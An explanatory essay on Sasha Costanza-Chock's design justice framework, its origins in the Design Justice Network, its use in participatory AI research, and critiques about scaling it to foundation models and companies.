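# Sasha Costanza-Chock's design justice framework: its influence and its critics

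## What design justice asks of designers

Design justice is an approach that examines how designed things, from software to city streets, distribute benefits and burdens among groups. Its adherents want the communities most affected by a design to lead the work. The Design Justice Network, a group of designers and community organisers, began to formulate the approach at a Detroit workshop in 2015. Sasha Costanza-Chock, a media scholar then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who uses they/them pronouns, developed it into a theory in a 2018 paper and a 2020 book. Researchers, teachers and working designers have since taken it up.

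### From a button to a body search

The main example in *Design Justice* (Costanza-Chock, 2020) is an airport body scanner. In June 2017, Costanza-Chock was flying home from Detroit and stepped into a millimetre-wave scanner. The operator had to press a blue button for male or a pink one for female. The software then compared the contours of the traveller's body with a statistical norm for that sex and marked any departure on an outline of a human figure. Costanza-Chock is nonbinary and trans, and the machine flags them whichever button the operator presses, at the groin for "female" and at the chest for "male".

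The Transportation Security Administration, which runs US checkpoints, confirms part of this. Its *Transgender/Non-Binary/Gender Nonconforming* says that officers pressed a male or female button based on how a traveller appeared to present, and that the software relied on that input. The description of the statistical norm inside the machine is Costanza-Chock's own.

The burden builds up in stages, none of which requires anyone to be hostile. A designer assumes that bodies are either male or female, so the interface makes the operator choose one. The software then flags differences from the chosen norm as possible threats, and the security protocol requires a pat-down. The rule for pat-downs relies on the same assumption, because the officer is supposed to be of the gender the traveller presents. In Detroit a male officer said he would do the search. Costanza-Chock objected, and the woman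 operating the scanner asked whether they preferred a male or female officer, then searched them herself in front of the queue. A cisgender traveller, one whose gender identity matches the sex assigned at birth, can use the same machine for years without learning that the operator makes a male/female choice.

Costanza-Chock acknowledges that, as a white US citizen with a post at MIT, they faced only a few embarrassing minutes after the alarm, whereas an immigrant might fear detention. They add that airport screening is also harder on Black women, whose hair officers search, on Sikh men and Muslim women who cover their heads, and on people with prostheses. The burden depends both on who is flagged and on what can happen to that person next.

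The same process can occur in ordinary web design. Designers often choose between two versions of a page by A/B testing, in which they assign visitors to the versions at random and keep the one that performs better. Suppose one version of a university's application form has "White, Non-Hispanic" already selected. Most applicants are white, so most save a click, and that version wins the test. Everyone else does slightly more work and receives a small insult. The error can also reinforce itself. A site that defaults to English loses some Spanish speakers, so its next test runs on the visitors who stayed and favours English again.

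### Who wrote it

Costanza-Chock writes that design justice is "not a term I created" and gives the Design Justice Network all credit for its key ideas. The record supports this. On 21 June 2015, thirty people met at the Allied Media Conference, a yearly Detroit gathering of activists, artists and media makers, for a session that Una Lee, Jenny Lee and Melissa Moore had planned and that Una Lee and Wesley Taylor presented. The Network's first zine, *Principles for Design Justice*, lists all thirty names, and Costanza-Chock's is not among them. Costanza-Chock joined later, serving on the steering committee and editing the Network's *Design Justice in Action* (2017).

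Workshop participants started from local stories of well-meant design. One concerned the EMPWR coat, a winter coat for homeless Detroiters that converts into a sleeping bag. Participants drew overlapping circles for those who took part in the design, those who benefited and those who were harmed, then placed each character from the story in them. They put homeless people in both the benefited and harmed circles, because the coat kept them warm but, in the participants' view, helped to perpetuate poverty by being presented as a solution to it. This is more a political judgement than an empirical finding, and somebody sleeping outside in January might well reject it. The exercise does show that the founders wanted to stop judging designs by the designer's good intentions.

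About thirty people came to the first full gathering in June 2016, according to *2016 Network Gathering* (Lee, 2016). This may be why MIT News, in *Design, power, and justice*, dates the Network to that year. Members revised the principles in 2017 and released the current ten in 2018. The tone softened. In the early drafts, designers were to "dismantle structures" of oppression; the first principle is now to sustain, heal and empower communities, and then to seek liberation. About three hundred people and organisations had signed the principles by the time of Costanza-Chock's book, and Allied Media Projects' *Design Justice Network* page puts the figure at over 2,700.

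Costanza-Chock turned these commitments into a theory. Their 2018 paper, also titled *Design Justice* and presented to the Design Research Society in Limerick, defines design justice as a field concerned with how the design of objects and systems distributes "risks, harms, and benefits" among groups. The book defines it as both a framework for analysis and a community of practice, and adds ableism to the list of oppressive systems. Costanza-Chock calls this later definition provisional and does not want it to replace the Network's text. They also report an objection from an anonymous reviewer, who saw a tension between one author setting out a framework and claiming to amplify a movement's knowledge. Costanza-Chock accepts the point and leaves the tension unresolved.

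### The ten principles

The Design Justice Network has ten principles, which it calls a living document. According to these principles, design should sustain and free communities, and its solutions should exploit neither people nor the earth. Designers should put the voices of those directly affected at the centre, treat everyone as an expert on their own experience, and act as facilitators. They should give more weight to a design's effect on a community than to their own intentions, and see change as emerging from an "accountable, accessible, and collaborative process" instead of arriving at its end. They should also share their knowledge and tools, and work towards outcomes that communities lead and control. Before proposing anything new, they should look for what already works locally, and they should honour traditional and Indigenous knowledge.

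The ten design justice principles are commitments without thresholds or tests. A designer can sign them all and still not know how much participation is enough, or what to do when an inclusive process produces a product that nobody can use.

### The matrix of domination

To explain why design so often burdens the same people, Costanza-Chock borrows the term "matrix of domination" from the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins. In *Black Feminist Thought* (1990), Collins used it to describe race, class and gender as interlocking systems of power, and she allowed for other systems. Each person experiences some mixture of penalty and privilege from these systems together, as Costanza-Chock did in the security line. Collins located both oppression and resistance at three levels, and Costanza-Chock finds design at each: a form that offers only two genders affects an individual, a platform's moderation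 rules shape a community, and the laws and software that allocate visas work through institutions.

The word "interlocking" matters because checking one category at a time can miss a harm. Costanza-Chock illustrates this with a classic case from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who introduced the term "intersectionality" in 1989. Black women sued General Motors for discrimination. The court found no sex discrimination because the company hired women, and insufficient evidence of racial discrimination because it hired Black people. But the women it hired were white and the Black workers on the line were men, so considering sex and race separately left the plaintiffs without a claim.

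The same thing can happen in a software audit. In an invented example with four groups of equal size, a face-analysis tool fails on 1 percent of white men, 5 percent of white women, 5 percent of Black men and 21 percent of Black women. An auditor who checks only sex finds a 13 percent failure rate for women, and one who checks only race finds the same rate for Black people, so both miss the 21 percent rate for Black women. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found a real pattern of this kind in their *Gender Shades* project, where commercial-style face analysis worked best on white men and worst on Black women. They had to build a new set of test images to measure it.

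Finer checks are harder to run because they split people into smaller groups. Five yes-or-no categories already make 32 groups, and some will contain very few people. The plaintiffs Crenshaw wrote about had the same problem, because some courts let them use only figures for Black women, who were usually too few to support a statistical claim. Costanza-Chock acknowledges that every added category brings complexity, time and cost, but thinks most people working on algorithmic bias could be persuaded to accept this.

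Costanza-Chock's next step is much more contentious. Even a thorough audit usually tests whether a system treats similar people alike. An auditor might send a university's admissions algorithm pairs of applications that differ only in gender and compare the decisions. Costanza-Chock wants the designers to debate first what a just distribution of places would be, such as a class that mirrors the population or one that makes up for past exclusion. Costanza-Chock concedes that designing for such a distribution would in many instances break existing US antidiscrimination law. One can accept the whole argument for intersectional audits, which is about detecting errors, and still reject this step because it depends on a view of what society owes to whom.

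### Equity, accountability, ownership

In the book, Costanza-Chock asks designers for equity, then accountability, then ownership, each a stronger demand than the last. Equity covers who gets paid to design and whom designers picture as the user. Costanza-Chock cites figures showing that women held 26 percent of US technology jobs, while Black women held 3 percent of programming jobs and Latinas 2 percent. Costanza-Chock thinks hiring more diverse teams would help but would leave designers picturing largely the same user. They cite research in which even diverse teams pictured someone from the dominant group unless the brief specified otherwise. Costanza-Chock also told MIT News that a very diverse Silicon Valley would still spend most of its effort on products for people with disposable income and constant broadband.

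Costanza-Chock also objects to user-centred design, the standard professional method, in which designers study users, test prototypes on them and refine the product in rounds. The method serves people who already use the product. People whom the product fits badly stay away, so later rounds don't account for their needs. Teams often fill the gap with personas, short fictional portraits of users, but Costanza-Chock found no systematic study of whether diverse personas lead to less discriminatory products. Costanza-Chock is harsher about disability simulation, in which a designer spends some time in a wheelchair. The designer lacks the skills of someone who uses one daily, overestimates what that person has lost, and tends to focus on changing the person's body, although the wheelchair user would rather have the building changed.

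Accountability, in the book's sense, means that the people most affected lead the process. The closest approach to this is participatory design, which Scandinavian trade unionists and sympathetic software developers created to give workers a say over new technology. In its best-known early success, the UTOPIA project, newspaper typographers and their union worked with researchers on a new page-layout program. Costanza-Chock draws heavily on this tradition but argues that it often narrowed as it spread, in the worst US cases becoming a way to collect product ideas. Even sincere practitioners tend to keep the power to call the meeting, choose who attends and make the final decisions. In a project on gentrification, a conventional participatory team might seat tenants beside landlords, developers and officials. A design justice team might interview all of them, but it would work under organisations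 that represent the people facing displacement, though it can be difficult to settle who may speak for such a community. Design justice therefore differs most from participatory design as companies practise it, and much less from the union version, which sought power for workers from the start.

The scanner illustrates the difference between consultation and leadership. When TSA (2022) announced gender-neutral screening in March 2022, it said it was working with the manufacturer on a new algorithm, and its administrator credited "close partnership with community stakeholders". The change promised a real improvement for travellers like Costanza-Chock, but the agency and its supplier still made the decision. By the book's standard, it would count as a better outcome without community control.

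Costanza-Chock goes further still in wanting communities to own both the design process and its results, materially as well as in spirit. When residents give a design team their ideas, the professionals usually keep the product, the patents and the credit, and Costanza-Chock calls such processes extractive. Community ownership is the demand that fits least easily with an ordinary firm, whose investors expect to own what it makes.

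### When the answer is not to build

Sometimes the analysis leads Costanza-Chock to reject a technology rather than try to improve it. One example is the software that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that one such tool wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones, and a debate followed about how to correct it. Costanza-Chock writes as a prison abolitionist and opposes putting more resources into tools that extend the prison system, even to make them less biased. They want to reduce pretrial detention as far as possible and eventually end it.

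Costanza-Chock supports refusing a technology even before anyone has proved it biased. In a 2019 talk, which Public Books printed as *Designing AI with Justice*, they praised more than 180 residents of a Brooklyn housing complex who were resisting a face-recognition lock on their building, although nobody yet knew how the system would prove unfair. Costanza-Chock also looks to engineers to resist. In 2018 over four thousand Google employees campaigned against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for image recognition in drone warfare, and by June the company had announced that it would drop the work. Microsoft employees pressed their company that summer to end a contract with the US immigration enforcement agency, but its leadership had not answered them when Costanza-Chock wrote.

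In the same talk, Costanza-Chock said they were "not ready to give up on machine learning", and gave a medical-style X-ray system as an example of something worth building with affected people at the centre. But they offer no general rule for deciding which systems are worth building, and their conclusion in the courtroom example depends mostly on the abolitionist premise. Someone who thinks that some defendants must be held before trial could accept all of ProPublica's error rates and conclude that the courts need a better tool.

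## How researchers, teachers and practitioners have used it

Researchers have used design justice to four different degrees. Some only cite it. Others use its questions to examine an existing system or body of research. A third group uses it as a method for running a study, so that it affects whom they recruit and what they let participants design. In the fullest use, the people affected decide what gets built and can stop it. People could gain that control without the framework, for example if a union won control over a scheduling tool and no one involved had heard of Costanza-Chock. Citing the book doesn't guarantee shared control either, since a paper's authors could cite it throughout and still make every decision themselves.

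### A lens on other people's work

Costanza-Chock's later research shows how much of the framework carries over to AI policy. In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini studied the people who audit AI systems, which means testing them against set criteria for problems such as bias. They presented the work at FAccT, the Association for Computing Machinery's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. They listed 438 people and 189 organisations connected with auditing, interviewed leading practitioners and surveyed 152 people, of whom 56 had taken part in an audit.

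The survey of working auditors addressed the book's concern about single-category checks. About 65 percent said they ran intersectional assessments, but too few shared their methods for the researchers to confirm this. Age, race and sex were the only protected categories that more than half said they considered. Alex Vaughan, chief science officer of the hiring-software company pymetrics, told the researchers that clients had no legal duty to test for very small groups and that the small samples made testing difficult.

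The researchers also asked auditors about the people AI systems might harm. Of the 46 who answered, 19 called it critical to involve those most at risk, but only two linked to documentation of having done so. Client confidentiality may explain part of the gap. An internal audit lead at a social media company reported seeing sessions with affected people produce lots of sticky notes and a couple of product tweaks, but never a change to the model, the code or the data.

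Costanza-Chock and colleagues recommended that audits directly involve the people most likely to be harmed, and pointed readers to the book and to design justice practitioners for methods. This is a weaker requirement than the book's, since auditors can involve people without letting them lead. Auditors still found it more controversial than mandatory audits or disclosure. Auditors often lack power themselves. Eighty percent had recommended changes that the system's owners did not make.

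The study used a conventional method, a survey of professionals, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not systematically include people who run community-based audits. They used design justice as a lens, drawing on it for questions to ask and for part of a recommendation.

In *Participatory AI Justice in HCI*, Lupetti, Zaga and Cila (2026) reviewed academic research on participatory AI, which involves affected people in the design, building or oversight of AI systems. They presented the review at CHI, the main conference in human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people use and design computer systems. They searched ACM publications from January 2019 to July 2025 and found 202 papers. They narrowed these to 65 by reading titles and abstracts, then to 26 after a further check for relevance.

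The reviewers then turned the ten principles into coding questions. For instance, the principles about empowering communities and avoiding exploitation became a question about what each project was for, and the principle that designers should act as facilitators became one about who ran it. The reviewers added their own question about at what stage of a system's development people took part.

Nine of the 26 papers came from CHI, three from FAccT and the rest from four other venues. Researchers based in the United States wrote 17 of the 26, and only one paper had an author at an institution in the Global South. The reviewers listed 12 papers under designing for justice, nine under developing responsible AI and four under empowering communities. The remaining paper, by Edenberg and Wood, is not on any of these lists, although its subtitle is "From Neutrality to Justice".

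Ten of the papers mainly offered theory or methods. Eighteen focused on the stage when people define the problem, before anyone builds a system. Participants have the best chance of changing or refusing a project at that stage, but a study that stops there cannot show whether the product reflected their views. Lupetti and colleagues conclude that justice-oriented participatory AI is still more an ambition than a reality.

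The review cannot show how common design justice is. To enter the search, a paper had to contain the phrase "participatory AI" somewhere and the words "design" and "justice" in its abstract, but it did not have to mention design justice. One of the 26 papers critiques a contest to predict reoffending held by a US agency, the National Institute of Justice, whose name includes the search word "justice". *Who Audits the Auditors?*, with Costanza-Chock as first author, appeared at one of the chosen conferences within the dates, but the search could not have found it because its abstract contains neither "design" nor "justice". The reviewers themselves applied the ten principles to the papers, so their coding does not show that the 26 research teams had used them.

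### A method for running a study

Markelius (2024), in *An Empirical Design Justice Approach to Identifying Ethical Considerations*, applied the framework to conversational robots. Nine adults in Gothenburg, Sweden, each attended three sessions over two weeks with a Furhat robot, a humanoid head with a projected face that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo language model. In the first session, each participant chose the robot's face, voice, name and personality. The later sessions covered questions that companies usually decide themselves, such as what the terms of service should say and who should be responsible when something goes wrong. Participants talked with the robot each time and gave an interview at the end.

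In the book, Costanza-Chock asks about a design's values, beneficiaries, sites and ownership, among other things. Ostrowski and colleagues added six topics for robots: entry and exit, autonomy, transparency, deception, futures and policies. Markelius later combined their version with two other frameworks.

The result was a map of twelve ethical concerns in four areas: talking to the robot, designing it, agreeing to its terms and having a relationship with it. Some were familiar, such as surveillance and emotional dependence. Letting people design more than the robot's looks raised others, including whether a robot should resemble a human at all and the conflict between making it lifelike and being open about what it is.

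The language model is long out of date, so the findings about its conversation are now mostly of historical interest, but the method is less dated. Markelius deliberately included Indigenous, queer and disabled people among the nine participants but did not present the group as representative of anyone else, following Costanza-Chock's point that a sample can rarely cover every form of inequality. The choice of a laboratory is harder to reconcile with a framework in which the site of design matters, and Markelius acknowledges that a real setting might have been better. The participants also proposed terms of service for a robot that nobody planned to deploy, so no company had to honour them.

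In *AMINA*, Mokhberi, Das and Ahmed (2026) worked with charitable groups run by Iranian immigrants, mostly in North America and Europe. They began by interviewing 27 people from 17 groups. Only five of the groups had the government registration that many fundraising platforms require. PayPal blocked one group's account after donors mentioned Iran in their comments. A member of another group described a Telegram post that falsely accused the group of sending $40,000 to a religious institute.

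The researchers used the interviews to set four goals for an AI assistant: to help with routine work, recognise informal groups, counter misinformation, and serve people with limited English or digital skills. Nine organisers, volunteers and donors then spent two hours designing it online. One sketched a tag that would let friends and established charities vouch for an unregistered group. Others proposed fact-checking buttons and voice controls. The researchers put these ideas into a prototype, so the participants influenced the design.

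Of the seven people who tried the prototype, five wanted a prominent panel answering false accusations, while two feared that it would plant doubts in donors' minds. One participant disliked giving charities numerical scores. Another was glad to see informal groups recognised but warned that scammers and money launderers might exploit the feature. The ten principles treat everyone as an expert on their own experience, which does not help much in settling disagreements like the one over the panel.

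Mokhberi and colleagues present co-design as a way of redistributing design authority, but their project, AMINA, gave participants some influence over features and no control. It is still a substantial use of design justice as a method. Interviewees had said they wanted technological help, but the researchers proposed the assistant and set its goals before the design session. Participants were unpaid. The first author, who has over a decade of experience in charitable work, recruited them through her own social media channels and through referrals. The people who receive the charities' aid took no part. The prototype had scripted answers, so its value in daily work remains unknown, and the researchers describe no arrangement for the groups to own or govern it.

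Makovska, Fletcher and Stoyanovich (2025), in *ONION*, applied the framework to a less visible decision, what a database records. Database designers often begin with an entity-relationship model, a diagram of the things a system will store, the facts about each and the links between them. A payroll table with a column for "employee gender" reflects such choices, as the airport scanner's two buttons did.

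In one workshop in Ukraine, six people, including donors, non-donors and representatives of a donation platform, modelled a blood-donation system. The non-donors' basic questions revealed that parts of the system familiar to insiders were unclear to everyone else. Participants told stories and drew diagrams, which experts turned into a formal model. The participants then checked the model before an outside expert reviewed it. Five people from two workshops gave feedback, and four found the process easy to understand.

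Makovska and colleagues list community ownership and leadership by those most affected among the principles of design justice, yet their procedure leaves the formal drafting and the final technical check to experts. This may be sensible for a database that has to work, but participants are still working under expert control.

### Guides and teaching

*The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (Hollanek, Pi and colleagues, 2025) describes HEAT, a toolkit for companies whose AI systems count as high-risk under the European Union's AI Act. The toolkit has seven "spaces", or areas of work, that a development team returns to throughout a project. The space on user-centred design links to the design justice principles and to an activity from the Design Justice Network's first zine as optional reading.

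Other parts of HEAT resemble the book's more demanding ideas. Before describing how its system will work, a team has to explain why the problem needs AI. The toolkit gives examples of companies that decided against using AI, including one that chose not to build a recommendation engine for a gambling product. It encourages teams to pay outside participants, which the AMINA researchers did not do, and includes a question about whether people could refuse to take part without harm to themselves or their communities. The Act makes this kind of participation voluntary.

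It is still unclear whether HEAT changes any products. Hollanek and colleagues developed its workflow with product managers and machine-learning practitioners, but they leave the results of user testing to later papers. They also cite research showing that people in industry seldom use AI ethics toolkits. Companies also have less legal reason to hurry now, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review (July 2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Even a team that followed every instruction would be using design justice as a method, and its managers would still decide what to do with what they heard.

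Hollanek and colleagues, writing for engineers, kept the word "stakeholder" while acknowledging that critics object to its roots in colonial land-taking. They knew of no adequate replacement, and some of their users read English as a second language. They also use short videos to explain ideas about power to product managers.

Some researchers have combined participation with teaching, and the CHI review includes two examples. Solyst and colleagues worked with Black girls who analysed AI systems and came up with ideas for fairer ones. Tanksley and colleagues ran an educational programme in which Black students discussed racist AI technologies and imagined alternatives. The review does not establish that either group of participants studied design justice by name, and it reports no change to the systems they criticised.

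### Who ended up deciding

Lupetti and colleagues judged that researchers and communities formed a truly symmetrical partnership in four projects, which makes these the most likely to have given communities real control over decisions. In San Diego, Whitney and colleagues worked with a coalition concerned about the city's smart streetlights, and one of the researchers sat on its steering committee. Together they held a "slightly dystopian" hackathon to mock up possible uses of the streetlight data. The coalition valued the mock-ups less as ideas than as a way to draw residents into an argument over how the city used data.

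Dillahunt and colleagues, whose team included community leaders and activists, explored alternative economic futures with Black and Brown working-class residents of Detroit. Halperin and colleagues built on existing community relationships to test a conversational program that records stories of housing insecurity. Asha and colleagues studied the difficulties women in the Global South face on public transport, to inform the design of self-driving vehicles.

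The count of four is open to doubt. When the reviewers coded how participation worked, they placed the housing and transport projects among ten papers that mainly exchanged information with participants. Only the San Diego and Detroit projects were classed both as symmetrical partnerships and as sharing, or trying to share, power. The reviewers had to infer much of this because authors tended not to describe how participation had unfolded.

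Eight of the 26 papers included a positionality statement, in which researchers explain how their background and position affect the work. Of the four partnership papers, only the Detroit and transport papers had one. A positionality statement is weak evidence of who made the decisions, but readers have even less evidence without one.

Participants can also have power over a research project without having power over the technology. The review describes shared research and campaigning in San Diego, but does not report that residents gained authority over the streetlights. In *Participatory AI & Social Justice*, a CHI panel abstract, Lupetti, Harrington and colleagues (2026) write that participation in AI more generally tends to be short-term and consultative, and sometimes conceals labour.

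The closer partnerships often depended on who the researchers were. Two of the researchers on the transport study grew up in Bangladesh, and one who worked on another paper in the review, about workplace technology in service jobs, had been a Starbucks barista for two years. Such ties bring trust and contacts, but no guide can prescribe them, and they are hard to sustain when funding ends or a researcher's life changes. Lupetti and colleagues therefore want long-term alliances with community organisations instead of projects that depend on individual academics. They also note that community and activist groups do important similar work without publishing it in academic venues. A search of conference papers will miss those groups, although they may be the most likely to have kept control of decisions.

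## Can it work at scale and inside companies?

The projects that gave communities the most control were local, such as the campaign over San Diego's streetlights. But many AI products are now built on a foundation model, a large model that a developer trains once and other organisations adapt to uses as different as drafting medical notes and detecting card fraud. Critics doubt that affected people can lead the design of something with so many uses, or that a company would let them.

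According to the chapter *Scaling Participatory Design*, researchers often talk about "scaling" without defining it. The objection here is about one system serving many different settings, which is a harder problem than finding more participants.

### The participatory ceiling

*Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) reviews attempts to give the public a say in these models and grades each one on a scale from consultation, where people state preferences, through inclusion and collaboration, to ownership, where people shape the whole process. The scale comes from *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which studied 80 research papers on participatory AI. Most of the projects in those papers asked people about particular settings of a system but did not let them make the key decisions.

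Foundation models did no better. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, crowd workers or contractors pick the better of two answers from a model. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices, then uses its scores to adjust the original model. Thousands of people can take part this way without influencing the goal, which the developer has already set.

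Anthropic went further with Collective Constitutional AI. A representative sample of 1,000 US adults voted on principles for a chatbot and could propose their own. The developers kept the principles that won broad agreement and dropped contested ones, such as those on whether the chatbot should put individual or collective good first. The participants influenced how the chatbot behaved, but had no say in whether Anthropic built it, what other data it was trained on or who could use it.

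Suresh and colleagues conclude that there is a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how far affected communities can shape a model intended for almost every use. They say this is because a few companies control the models and have little incentive to share that control, and because participation depends on local knowledge, which is hard to apply to a model with no particular setting. For example, a high-school teacher can say a lot about the risks of an AI tutor in her own classroom, but to say whether a general model should value respect more than clarity, she has to guess at situations she may never see.

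Changing the owner would not remove the ceiling because, as Suresh and colleagues point out, a university, a government or an open-source group would also need some central body to run the model's development. Their evidence is a qualitative reading of examples they chose themselves, none later than early 2024. It describes what developers had tried by then and cannot prove that nothing better is possible.

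Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), working in the Scandinavian tradition of participatory design, reach a similar view in *Participatory AI*. They note that training a foundation model can cost more than a billion dollars, and judge that no community-based process can realistically overcome such barriers. They therefore focus on systems that people build on top of the models, for places such as schools, farms and factories. They ask who should govern the underlying model but do not claim to have the answer.

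### The cost of fifty panels

The cost of participation is a separate problem from disagreement, and a hypothetical example shows its rough size. Suppose a developer sets up panels in 50 settings, such as clinics, schools and newsrooms. Each panel has 12 members, who attend ten two-hour meetings. That makes 600 people and 12,000 paid hours, or $480,000 at $40 an hour. Facilitators, interpreters and engineers' time would add to the bill, perhaps several times over. Even at ten times $480,000, the panels would cost less than half a percent of a billion-dollar training run.

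Now suppose the clinics want frank answers about drug overdoses and the schools want the model to refuse. The developer can satisfy both by giving the model different instructions in each setting. But if the newsrooms object to training on copyrighted articles and the clinics don't mind, the developer can't satisfy both, because all 50 settings share the same trained model. The same problem arises if they disagree about whether to build the model at all.

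Under majority voting, each panel would have one-fiftieth of the vote. A rule that keeps only what nearly everyone accepts, like the one Anthropic's developers used, leaves out disputes that may matter most to a minority. The design justice rule that the most affected should lead doesn't resolve this either, because different people are most affected in each setting. Even with twice the budget for panels, the developer would still have to choose whose answer governs the shared model.

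### Moving participation closer to use

Suresh and colleagues propose moving much of the participation from the foundation model to two added layers. The "subfloor" holds shared data, audits and rules for one field, such as medicine, and a non-profit, union or local government might own it. The "surface" is a particular tool in a particular place, where the people affected can also decide not to use it.

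Their medical example concerns software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. A single clinic would have too few recordings of less common dialects to test the software properly, but patient organisations could pool recordings. A group in a mostly Black community might contribute speech in African American Language and ask auditors to look for errors in maternal care. An organisation of Asian American immigrants might contribute other accents and flag risks in mental health care. The organisations could use the pooled recordings to improve a shared speech model and check it for both sets of risks. Each hospital would then decide with its own patients whether to use the tool, without repeating all of this work.

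The middle layer could also put pressure on the model's developer. One newspaper or freelance writer has little power over what goes into the training data, but a union such as the NewsGuild, which represents US media workers, could negotiate a licence for its members' work or demand that developers remove it.

The paper's three cases are all hypothetical, although Suresh and colleagues discussed each with an expert in the field. They acknowledge that the layers would make it harder to say who is responsible for a harm. A subfloor with a very broad scope, such as the whole English language, could also recreate the central control that the proposal is meant to avoid.

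Meg Young, who co-wrote the paper, is more hopeful in another work from the same year. *Participation versus scale* (Young, Ehsan et al., 2024) describes three differences between commercial AI and community participation. Companies centralise development, while participatory projects distribute it. Companies calculate who their public is, while communities identify themselves. Companies tend to value public input for its usefulness, while the participatory tradition values it for its own sake. Young and colleagues think different arrangements could change these conflicts. They argue that commercial AI needed heavy investment in infrastructure before it could work in many places, and that participation needs investment in its own infrastructure.

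Elmqvist and colleagues adopt this argument and cite Nekoto and colleagues, who built machine translation for more than 30 African languages with the help of contributors who had no formal training. The project is good evidence that participation need not stay small. But translation is unusually easy to divide, since speakers of one language can mostly judge their own translations without needing agreement from speakers of another. Investment in infrastructure could pay for panels and pooled data, but it would not resolve disagreements between newsrooms and clinics that wanted different things from one model.

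### What Costanza-Chock says about practicality

*Design Justice* came out four years before the papers on foundation models, so the doubts it addresses are earlier and broader. When Costanza-Chock presented the framework in Limerick in 2018, someone in the audience said it sounded nice but was not practical or possible in real life. Costanza-Chock answers that designers have to set out a vision of the world they want. Costanza-Chock also says that designers who ignore questions of process because they need to ship a product are arguing that the ends justify the means. This is a fair defence of having an ideal, but it gives the questioner no reason to think a working team could meet it.

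Costanza-Chock concedes that time and money are limited, so a team often has to choose between including more people and finishing the product. Costanza-Chock also accepts that an inclusive process can produce something of no use to the community, while a closed one can produce something people love. These tensions are "not fully resolvable", Costanza-Chock says, but designers should still attend to both process and outcome. A company could agree with all of this and still decide that, for a product with millions of users, finishing should usually come before including more people.

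Costanza-Chock writes that a design justice team, like any other, can work quickly or slowly, and that the work will get easier as each field develops its own tools. They also suggest that a more just result may be worth a slower process. They give no timings to show that such teams can work quickly, and by suggesting that delay may be worthwhile, they accept much of what the critic said.

Another complaint is that design by committee produces mediocre work. Costanza-Chock replies that a team can delegate, for instance by letting a skilled illustrator do the illustrations. They also cite the body that sets standards for the web, which recommends committees of about ten to fifteen people and takes comments from a larger public mailing list. This example shows that shared decisions can produce something used worldwide, but it is weaker evidence that the people most affected can lead at that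 scale, since almost everyone who uses the web is outside the committee.

Costanza-Chock's most useful example for the scale debate is a design team working with a fishing community whose water is polluted by a petrochemical plant upstream. The team could make filters, which would remove much of the pollution from drinking water, or campaign to stop the plant polluting. Costanza-Chock suggests that it might do both, and more generally that teams should develop a radical proposal alongside each practical product. Communities that use a foundation model face a similar choice. They can adapt the model to their own needs, as the patient organisations would, or try to change how the developer trains it, as the writers' union would. They can usually adapt the model sooner, but that leaves the source of the problem in place.

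### Many designs or one

Costanza-Chock also answers the charge that designing for everyone leads to bland products that nobody loves. They describe a small house in Uruguay with a sleeping loft reached by a steep ladder. Many disabled people, older people and small children cannot use the loft. Costanza-Chock would still keep it, because it gives others pleasure and uses the space well, but would change the narrow front door and its raised sill, which can keep a wheelchair user out of the whole house. Design justice, they write, should work as a prism that produces many designs, each suited to a particular group, not a funnel that leaves only the few options everyone can use.

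This answers the complaint about blandness well but strengthens the scale objection. A builder can put up a different house for each family, but a foundation model is appealing because thousands of organisations share the cost of one. If each group needs its own design, somebody has to pay for and maintain all of them. The prism fits the layers that Suresh and colleagues propose, where a hospital and a newsroom can adapt the same model differently, but it doesn't help with the training decisions they share.

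Costanza-Chock accepts large shared systems in some cases. In *Just Tech* (2022), a Microsoft Research podcast interview with Mary Gray, who later co-wrote the paper on the participatory ceiling, they discussed apps that diagnose skin disease. These apps work better on white skin because their training images underrepresent other skin types. Costanza-Chock favoured collecting far more varied images from around the world, and thought accurate and equitable apps could save many lives. They also agreed that communities need more dermatologists. Unlike a custom-built house, a diagnostic tool suits a shared system because patients everywhere want much the same thing from it, a correct diagnosis.

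### The commercial objection

Even where a shared system could be controlled locally, a company might not want to give up any control. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) wrote that in a corporate context design justice "can almost be seen as an oxymoron". They thought it appeared impossible to design truly just machine-learning products, given the "extractive and oppressive capitalist logics" surrounding such products. In a later version, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022) narrowed the claim slightly by calling those logics "often oppressive" and specifying corporate environments. They also warned that something similar can happen in the public sector.

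They are sympathetic critics. They list design justice among the approaches that treat participation as a matter of justice, and one of them, Laura Forlano, helped organise the Limerick conference track where Costanza-Chock presented the framework. They object to what companies do with participation.

Part of their argument is economic. Early in a product's life, consultation can pay for itself by improving the design. Investors then expect the product to reach new markets without a matching rise in costs. But each new market brings people the company has not consulted, so it must either pay for more participation or rely on what the first group said. Sloane and colleagues say companies would have to set aside money for continuing participation. This is demanding, but it suggests the obstacle is not quite as absolute as "oxymoron" implies. A developer that spends a billion dollars on training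 could easily afford the 50 hypothetical panels, while a start-up with $2 million could not.

Companies appear to face the same pressures. Suresh and colleagues cite *Going Public*, for which Groves and colleagues interviewed practitioners in commercial AI labs. The barriers included a lack of resources, poorly aligned incentives, intellectual property claims and the difficulty of turning varied feedback into engineering work. Suresh and colleagues add that a community advisory board can expose a company to public criticism, and that a company with no legal liability for harm has less reason to look for it.

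Some of these problems also occur outside business. A non-profit with a small grant and a tight deadline may consult people as superficially as a company does. Delgado and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers who had written papers on participatory AI, and they said their limited time and money conflicted with their hopes of empowering participants. Some projects used other people or algorithms as proxies for the people affected.

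Costanza-Chock accepts much of the economic criticism. According to a review published by HASTAC, an academic network for the humanities and technology, *Design Justice* argues that firms that have to produce for a mass market end up making one-size-fits-all products. The book also quotes the journalist Laurie Penny, who contrasts the young residents of a start-up house, who might want pizza delivered by drone, with low-income families who want health care. A company has more reason to build the drone because the people who want it can pay.

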